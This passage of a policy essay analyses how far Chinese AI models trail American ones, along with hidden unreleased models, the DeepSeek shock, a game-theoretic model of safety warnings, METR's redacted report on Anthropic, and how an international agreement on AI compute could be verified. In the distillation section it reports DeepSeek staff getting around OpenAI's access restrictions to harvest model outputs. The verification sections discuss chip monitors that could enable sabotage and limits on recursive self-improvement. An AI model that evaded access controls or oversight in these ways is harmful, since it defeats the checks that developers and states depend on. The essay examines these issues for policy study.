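The lag also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It had reached 93 days by December only because no better open model had appeared. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day and drops when the next strong model arrives, so China looks closest just after a release.

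The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That score falls between those of two OpenAI models released in March and April, so the lag was six to seven months. The estimate came too early to include Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills directly. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure came from 70 short tasks and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks, which need long chains of correct steps. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models because it made no special effort to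 get the best out of them. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that Moonshot's October model performed about as well as an American one from June, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

Dan Wang's estimate of six to nine months, mentioned earlier, describes the present lead, but the headline of Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, is a forecast that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months" because of export controls and a crackdown on copying. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects to need 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If Moonshot started each cycle two months behind, as it did in November, and no other Chinese company released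 anything better, the lag would peak at about eight months with a six-month cycle and 14 months with a 12-month one.

| Test | Chinese model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Short hacking tasks and simulated attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
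| Simulated attacks, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months | Release dates in AISI |

### One model, three different lags

The US government runs its own tests through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind US models. DeepSeek's published benchmarks implied a lag of only about two months, although the company itself estimated three to six months, according to Asia Times.

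CAISI tested models on nine benchmarks in five fields and used a statistical model to estimate how hard each question was and how able each AI was. On the resulting scale, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a question that V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

DeepSeek's model did well in mathematics and science. It solved 97% of the problems on one mathematics test, against 92% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It did much worse on tests with private questions. It scored 44% on a private programming test, against 78% for GPT-5.5, and 46% on a partly private test of abstract reasoning, against 79%. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, so giving mathematics more weight would have made the measured gap smaller.

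The Commerce Department has an interest in showing that American models lead, but CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can tune their models for public tests, and their questions sometimes leak into training data, so private tests are probably a better guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar problems.

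Ordinary work may be an even harder test. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks, while open models struggled even with those.

Averages over longer periods also differ. Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the first part of 2026. Just Security puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at about seven months. These figures are compatible because the first two include American open models and the last includes years when Chinese laboratories had only just started. For models that both sides can test, most of the evidence points to a lag of three to eight months.

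### What Chinese laboratories cannot see

All these estimates compare models that developers have released or shared with testers. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An unreleased Claude model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. So a Chinese estimate that relies on public models will understate how far behind China is.

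Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in June and releases it in October, and a Chinese laboratory matches it in January. The Chinese laboratory will think it is three months behind, but it has taken seven months to reach what the Americans had in June. The same delay between finishing and releasing a model let a firm build a secret lead in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

The error could grow if American companies kept future frontier models for internal use only, which Mills reports they are debating internally. The best public American model would then stay the same while the companies' internal models improved. A Chinese laboratory would match the last public model within months and might conclude that it had caught up with the United States.

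In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Chinese laboratories without access could read about the model but not test it themselves, and the public evidence left some doubt about its abilities. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) reviewed that evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear gain in finding them. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June, so anyone who judged the American frontier by public releases was about two months out of date.

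Safeguards hide some ability even in released models. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous flagship, against leading American models with their safeguards switched off. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. On a set of 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. A Chinese laboratory using the public versions would have run into refusals and learned less about what the models could do.

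Chinese laboratories can tell from the proofs and the news reports that better, hidden models exist, but they get only a rough idea of how much better those models are or when they were ready. A laboratory that tries to correct for hidden models has to guess, and it may guess too high.

### What could make the real gap smaller

Chinese laboratories may also have better models than they have released, but recent practice suggests that any unreleased advantage is small. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro within two weeks of publishing their weights. It is also short of chips. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model* reports that the company suspended new subscriptions in the summer of 2026 because it could not serve more users. Such a company has little compute to spare for a much larger secret model. A military or state laboratory might behave differently, and outsiders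 would be less likely to know.

Spies and staff who change employers could bring China stolen weights or training methods, which would shrink the gap. Stolen test results would not change the gap, but Beijing would learn from them how large it is, without the error that comes from relying on public models.

Distillation is the most disputed route. A developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than working everything out from scratch. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of output from American models. According to a disclosure quoted by Just Security, DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect answers automatically and found ways around OpenAI's access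 restrictions. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as part of a wider Chinese effort to make up for a shortage of computing power.

Chinese writers reject much of this. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from its own new designs. The commentator She Zongming argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro proves this, because it improved after American companies had strengthened their defences. The improvement does not prove this, because Moonshot could have collected American models' answers before then, and the defences may not work well.

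The source of China's progress matters if the United States is thinking of slowing down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning staff. They ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If distillation explains much of China's progress, a slower American frontier would slow China too, and today's lag would be a poor guide to how soon China could overtake. If Chinese laboratories rely mainly on their own work, they would keep their pace and close the gap.

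### How Chinese leaders describe the gap

The heads of Chinese laboratories have often been less confident in them than American headline writers have. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that people spoke of a one- or two-year gap with the United States, but that the real difference was between originality and imitation.

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said that China's open models had made some people think China had overtaken the United States, but that the gap "may actually be widening". Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of leapfrogging OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. His reason was that American laboratories could devote huge amounts of compute to research for the next generation of models, while Chinese ones used most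 of theirs to serve customers.

The speakers knew their own shortages at first hand, and their statements fit the American estimates of compute. But they also had reasons to sound modest, because a laboratory that wants chips or state support gains little by announcing that it has already caught up.

Outside the laboratories, opinion shifts with each release. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, which defended Moonshot, 佘 (2026) wrote in October that Kimi K3 had cut the gap from more than a year to about four months. Chinese models then had two quiet months while American companies released one flagship after another, and Chinese readers began to ask whether their country's models were finished. 佘 greeted Kimi K3.1 Pro with the English words "China is back". Nothing suggests that China's underlying position changed that much in three months. A lag that grows daily and drops at each release would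 produce roughly these swings in opinion.

The Chinese government's official position has been that China is catching up in AI but still has serious weaknesses. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China had become much stronger in AI but was still weak in basic theory and key technologies. He urged officials to recognize the gap and redouble their efforts.

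Beijing's actions suggest that it doesn't see the gap as an emergency measured in months. The China specialist Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are focused on spreading AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors rather than on reaching AGI. In January 2026, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, Beijing told its agents to block imports of Nvidia's H200, the best chip that Washington would let it buy. A government that thought a few months would decide everything would probably have bought the chips. But Beijing might have been bargaining, or have judged that dependence on American suppliers was the greater danger. It later let some companies buy H200s.

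### The DeepSeek shock

The clearest American misjudgment so far came in January 2025. DeepSeek had released its V3 model in late December, and on 20 January it released R1, a version trained to reason step by step. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January as investors decided that a small Chinese company had matched the best American models for less than $6 million. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value, a record for one day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

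The $5.6 million cost figure was real, but it covered much less than many people thought. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 calculated it by assuming a rent of $2 an hour for the 2.788 million hours of training on Nvidia H800 chips. The report stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the price of the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used would have cost about $61 million, 11 times as much. The figure was also for V3, while most of the excitement was about R1.

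So people were comparing the price of one successful training run with the entire budgets of American companies. Dario Amodei made a fairer comparison in an essay that month. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, that costs were falling quickly everywhere, and that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older. He considered this about on trend. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, but later measurements broadly support him.

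People also disagreed about how many chips DeepSeek had. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, said that it had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, made up of about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s (which calculate about as fast) and 30,000 much weaker H20s. Together these would equal about 24,500 H100s, about half of Wang's figure but still 12 times the number of chips in DeepSeek's report. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully bought H800s.

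Later tests confirmed that R1 was good but behind the frontier. Raschka puts it 130 days behind at launch. SemiAnalysis scored V3 at 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95.5 on a combined set of benchmarks, but GPT-4o was seven months older. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release.

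The alarm was therefore only partly justified. Some Americans had believed that the United States had a long lead. In a House committee's report on DeepSeek, quoted in Daily AI Bites' *US-China AI War Escalates*, an American AI executive dismissed talk of an 18-month lead and said it was "closer to three months". R1 showed that the belief in a long lead was wrong. But many investors then concluded that compute no longer mattered much, even though DeepSeek's founder had said that the chip embargo was his main problem.

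### What the alarm changed

Several of the policies and spending plans that people associate with DeepSeek came before the crash of 27 January 2025. Microsoft announced its $80 billion spending plan at the start of the month. The Biden administration issued a rule on worldwide chip exports on 13 January. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January. Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI on 23 January.

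Other measures were direct responses to DeepSeek. Texas, other states and several foreign governments banned its app from government devices. In April 2025 Washington required a licence to sell H20 chips to China. Officials had already discussed this under Biden, so DeepSeek probably hastened the decision but was not its only cause. Washington reversed course in July. That month the government's AI Action Plan called for leading American open-weight models. Trump had ordered the plan before the panic, but DeepSeek's success with an open model made this call easier to justify.

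Nvidia's shares fell because investors expected AI companies to need fewer chips. The companies instead bought far more, and the shares reached a new high by mid-2025.

### Another missile gap?

The DeepSeek shock resembled the missile gap in some ways. A rival published an impressive number that outsiders could not fully verify, and people who already wanted more spending or tighter controls used it to support their case. In both cases, much of the American buildup was already under way.

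The missile gap and the response to DeepSeek's R1 differ more than they are alike. The Soviet Union had four launchers when American analysts expected scores or hundreds, while R1 was within months of the best American models. Americans in 1960 thought they were behind, but after R1 most experts still thought the United States was ahead and disagreed about how far. Anyone could also download R1 and test it the day it was released, whereas analysts had to wait for satellites to count Soviet launchers.

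Kimi K3 caused a second alarm even though its weights were open. In July 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that the new model could narrow the gap to weeks. DW wrote that it had rocked financial markets. Within a week of the model's release, a joint British and American test found it well behind in hacking. The test was preliminary, and its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability relied on a single benchmark, but it gave officials better evidence than share prices did.

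In the late 1950s the Soviet Union, then the weaker side, exaggerated its strength. In AI, the United States is ahead and keeps its best models private, so China may misjudge the gap more than the United States does, by thinking it is closer than it is. Under the race formula, a trailing side that makes this mistake takes fewer precautions in the hope of winning.

### Who gains from a close race

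American companies have often stressed how close China is, for different purposes. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". In the same document it asked for protection from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material. Amodei used DeepSeek to argue for stricter chip controls. Jensen Huang, whose company wanted to sell more chips in China, drew the opposite conclusion about export controls from much the same premise. He told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, then said that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States.

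Journalists and newsletter writers have a milder incentive. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), complains that the story of China surely catching up spreads further than a more complicated account because it is simple.

Some companies and officials instead have reasons to make the American lead look large. AI companies have to persuade investors that rivals can't easily copy their products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department defends the export controls and houses CAISI, used the test of Kimi K3 to announce that the United States continued to lead.

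OpenAI and Lutnick both had an interest in what they claimed, and each chose the measure that suited the policy they supported. But OpenAI was right that the lead was a matter of months, and Lutnick was right that Kimi K3 was behind. Outsiders can now check the size of the lead in public models within days of a release. For models that companies haven't released, governments and investors still depend largely on what the companies and their employees choose to tell them.

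## What can rivals reveal without speeding up the race?

A laboratory can disclose how good its best model is, how many chips it has, whether it has slowed down, how it keeps its models safe, or what dangers it has found. Each disclosure gives rivals different information, so a laboratory that wants to be open can choose what to reveal.

| What a racer reveals | What a rival learns | Likely effect on the race |
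|---|---|---|
| How capable its best model is | The size of the gap | More caution if the gap is wide, less if it is narrow |
| Its total compute | How fast it could go, but not how far it has got | Small, because rivals can already make rough estimates |
| Evidence of restraint | Whether it has stopped or slowed | Makes slowing down safer for the rival, if the news arrives quickly |
| Its safety methods | How to take precautions at less cost in time | Lower risk, unless the methods also make models more capable |
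| A warning about a hazard | That the danger is real, and perhaps that the racer is advanced enough to have found it | Depends on what the rival infers |

Even safety methods, which seem the easiest thing to share, can speed up the race if they also improve the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research. It also made chatbots useful enough to sell, so a company that copied it got a more useful product as well as a safer one.

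Evidence of restraint can also mislead. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records that on 30 November 2026 a British MP asked the Foreign Office about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. But a company can keep training a model it hasn't released, so rivals can infer little from a pause in releases about whether development has slowed.

### When a safety warning hints at progress

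In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Defenders learned that they had flaws to fix, but competitors also learned that Anthropic had a model that could find them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory, A, that may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A knows how advanced its research is, but its rival, B, does not. If A publishes a warning, outside defenders act on it, which makes an accident less likely. The warning proves that the danger is real but contains no technical instructions or test scores. B then either keeps to its schedule or accelerates.

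The warning makes rushing look riskier to B, because B now knows the danger is real. But advanced projects are more likely to find dangerous capabilities, so the warning also suggests that A is advanced and that B has more to gain from catching up. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories that find evidence of such capabilities are advanced, and B gains from accelerating only if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is above 60%.

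An advanced laboratory has a valuable lead to protect, so it loses 3 units if B accelerates, while a less advanced one loses only 1. A also has to pay for outside checks and for removing dangerous details from the report, which costs anything from 0 to 12 units. Suppose that a warning is worth 4 units to A before those costs. B's best response depends on who warns:

- If B never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. Then 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and B would want to accelerate.
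- If B always accelerated, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that only 44% of warnings would come from them. Accelerating would no longer be worthwhile.
- In equilibrium, B accelerates after 61% of warnings. Advanced laboratories publish 18% of their dangerous findings and the others publish 28%. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced laboratories, so B is indifferent.

Silence is therefore poor evidence of safety, especially from a laboratory near the front of the race. In the example, two laboratories have the same evidence and would each have to spend 3 units on a report, but only the less advanced one speaks up.

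### Why voluntary warnings can still lower the risk

In the example, 3.25 of the 4 units come from an outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. Without that reward, A gains from a warning only by reducing the risk of an accident that would hurt it too. It also has to pay for the report and may lose ground to B. So A will warn only if it expects defenders to remove more risk than B's haste would add.

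In the example, defenders lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and B raises that chance by 4 points if it accelerates. Warnings therefore reduce risk if B accelerates after fewer than 75% of them. With no reward, B accelerates after only 11% of warnings.

The benefit is small, though, because laboratories publish only about 4% of their dangerous findings when they get no reward. The benefit also depends on A counting the damage that B's haste might cause. A company that cared only about its own users might issue a warning that protected them but put other people in more danger.

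A reward leads to more warnings but also makes B accelerate after more of them. A reward of about 1.7 units lowers the risk most. If the reward is above 4.2 units, public warnings do more harm than good. The published warnings would still be accurate, so a government that checked only their accuracy would miss this harm.

### A private channel for warnings

Ding then lets A report to defenders without B finding out. The private channel reaches fewer defenders, so a report lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3. A private report is therefore worth 0.25 units less to A than a public one.

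An advanced laboratory loses 3 units if B accelerates, so it will warn publicly only if the chance of this is at most 0.25/3, or about 8%. If B accelerated more often, every advanced laboratory would report privately. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, and B would have no reason to accelerate in response. So B's chance of accelerating after a public warning falls from 61% to about 8%.

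| | No reward | Reward of 3.25 units |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B accelerates after a public warning, public channel only | 11% | 61% |
| Same, with a private channel as well | 8% | 8% |
| Cut in accident risk, public channel only | 0.020 points | 0.024 points |
| Same, with a private channel as well | 0.024 points | 0.159 points |

The cuts in risk are small because they are averages over all projects, and four out of five projects find no evidence of danger. The private channel helps most when someone is already paying laboratories to report. With that reward, adding the channel makes the cut more than six times as large, while without the reward, Ding's formulas show the channel increasing the cut by less than a fifth.

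The result also requires that the private channel never leaks and that B has a real chance of catching up. If A's lead were too large to overcome, news of A's progress would discourage B.

Anthropic's Mythos announcement included test results as well as a warning, so it only partly matches the case in the model. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme giving selected security experts access to its models, but it had started that programme two months earlier. Ding concludes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

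### How OpenAI responded to a rumour

Mathematics provides better evidence of a laboratory reacting to a rival's progress. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a prize of $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had solved the one about the equations of fluid motion. The effort began after OpenAI researchers heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Within about a day they had set the model to work on every Millennium problem still open. It found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first AI agents started.

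The rumours seem to have come from the work of two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Willison (2026) writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the two had worked on related problems for almost a year and made a breakthrough on 15 August. Scientific American describes their result as a key step towards solving the fluid problem. If that result was the source of the rumours, OpenAI was responding to an exaggerated account of a rival's progress.

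Buckmaster gives a different account of how OpenAI's effort began. He says OpenAI already had a team on the problem and, after hearing of the pair's work, concentrated on a part that mathematicians had often ignored. If so, OpenAI also learned from the leak which part of the problem to work on. The pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the drafts had reached its model. He says the company did not answer his question about training, but told him that the model did not look up user data.

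OpenAI also cited the rapid improvement of its own model as a reason for the effort, so it might have tried the problems soon anyway. In addition, a mathematical proof is not a dangerous product. The episode shows that a laboratory may redirect a powerful model within days of hearing that a rival has succeeded, but it is not evidence that the laboratory will drop safety precautions to catch up.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

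Anthropic said it withheld evidence about its own progress because it feared helping its rivals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks in 2026 and interviewed its staff. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that using AI in research probably caused most of the speedup.

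METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its conclusions but omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it had removed material "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know that the published evidence is incomplete.

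Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. Readers can learn that METR saw no clear bottleneck, but they can't check its reasons.

Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August 2026, left a different impression in its public version than in its private one. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speed-up factor of just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks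 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Legislators have had no better access. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

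Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He said that the refusal added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This would be a private channel like the one in Ding's model, though a committee might find it hard to keep the evidence confidential if it wanted to use it to argue for a new law.

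Secrecy is easiest to justify for details that a competitor could copy, such as how Anthropic trains its models. But rivals could already learn from METR's public conclusion that Anthropic was speeding up and that using AI for research was producing results. The redactions therefore protected Anthropic's methods but not the news most likely to make competitors hurry, and they prevented the public from checking that news. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of METR's access but wants Congress to obtain the full report.

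Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knows about the risks of AI comes from the companies. This makes it more important to check the companies' claims. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it depends on companies for access to their data, and they give it free use of their models.

### Why states find inspections dangerous

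Two companies in the same country can share an evaluator and a court system, but states have to rely on inspections that each side accepts. An inspector who can confirm that a country is keeping an agreement may also learn enough to help someone attack that country. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conflict between transparency and security is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. An agreement is possible only if inspections can reveal enough to keep each side from suspecting the other of cheating, without revealing so much that the inspected country becomes less safe than it would be in an arms race.

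The Soviet Union faced this problem in 1961, when it had four ICBM launchers, all unprotected. Moscow could have proved there was no missile gap by letting American inspectors visit them, but the inspectors would have learned exactly where to aim. They would also have confirmed the weakness that Gilpatric announced that October.

States also have reason to worry about who the inspectors work for. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying. Coe and Vaynman study Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, as well as great-power rivalries before the Second World War and the superpower rivalry after it.

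Satellites made arms control easier to agree on during the Cold War because each superpower could count the other's missile silos without entering its territory. In their 1972 agreements on strategic weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide missiles from them. Both countries had already photographed the silos, so the agreements revealed little new.

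Satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried, so under the later START treaties, inspectors went to the missile bases and counted the warheads. The host country could cover them, which let inspectors confirm the number without seeing the design.

### Checking compute instead of missiles

An agreement to limit AI would need a similar solution, but data centres are harder to check than silos. A silo has one purpose, while a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A small number of chips can also matter. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which is less than 0.1% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China has now. The most capable models need far larger clusters, which are easier to find, but a country that hid a few thousand chips could still do useful experiments.

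*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Anyone breaking the rules would have to defeat several of these checks at once. Three independent checks that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have an 87.5% chance of catching it.

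The devices could serve the same purpose as the covers on the warheads. If a country promised to halt a training run, a meter might show that the chips were drawing almost no power without revealing anything about the model. It is harder to confirm that busy chips are only serving customers, because the inspector needs to know something about the work. Baker and colleagues say that many of the necessary devices do not exist yet or still need thorough testing. Each side would also have to be sure that the other had not built a hidden function into them.

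Some proposals from 2026 would require closer inspection. White told Byrne's committee that Amodei's latest essay includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. To check such a limit, inspectors would need to know how much AI was speeding up a company's research, which power meters can't measure. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence on that question because it might help competitors. If the company won't show that evidence to a British parliamentary committee, it is hard to imagine Washington letting Chinese inspectors see it.

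### Channels between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the meeting nor the agreement set up inspections or an exchange of data on compute. The agreement also required little of either country, because neither had to give up any advantage in developing AI or let the other check its compliance.

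The two countries can also talk at the G20, a group of major economies to which both belong. In a UK Parliament answer on 3 December 2026, the British minister Chris Elmore said that Britain's AI Security Institute would publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. He added that Britain would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when it leads the group. Standards could help the two countries even if they agreed on no limits, because a rival gives more weight to a test result when it accepts how the test works. But Elmore did not say what the standards would cover, and standards alone would not give either country access to the other's data centres.

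### Could visibility help a saboteur?

A state that learns how close its rival is to superintelligence may decide to attack instead of racing or slowing down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on that threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first perhaps by secretly interfering with training and ultimately by bombing data centres. Because each state expects this, it has less reason to try.

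This kind of deterrence needs visibility, because a state can't punish a project it doesn't know about and might attack a harmless one by mistake. Better information can make an attack more or less likely, depending on what the state already believes. Suppose a state will attack if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival is about to build superintelligence. If it has little information and puts the chance at 30%, it holds back, but with perfect information it would attack in the 30% of cases where the rival was close. If it instead puts the chance at 60%, it attacks, and perfect information would prevent the attack in the 40% of cases where the rival wasn't close. Openness therefore protects a country when its rivals overestimate its progress, but endangers it when they underestimate that progress.

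Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states could see enough for MAIM to work. Large data centres are visible, but a breakthrough in algorithms may not be, and progress could come too fast for a rival to notice in time. Efforts to see more, such as planting spies in laboratories, could look like preparations for sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, argue that MAIM lacks the clear line that nuclear deterrence has. Everyone would recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves by degrees, and no single training run marks the point at which a rival has to act.

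The danger also depends on which facts a state reveals. Anyone with satellite photographs can already find a data centre the size of Horinger, so publishing its total compute would help an attacker little. Its network layout, its engineers' names and the timing of an important training run would help much more. A power meter does not need to record any of these, except perhaps the timing.

Inspectors could also make sabotage easier, because a device that monitors chips might provide a way to interfere with them. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quicker to use force in a crisis. A country that suspected its rival's monitoring devices could be used for sabotage would have reason to disconnect them then,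 and the rival might take the loss of data as proof of cheating.
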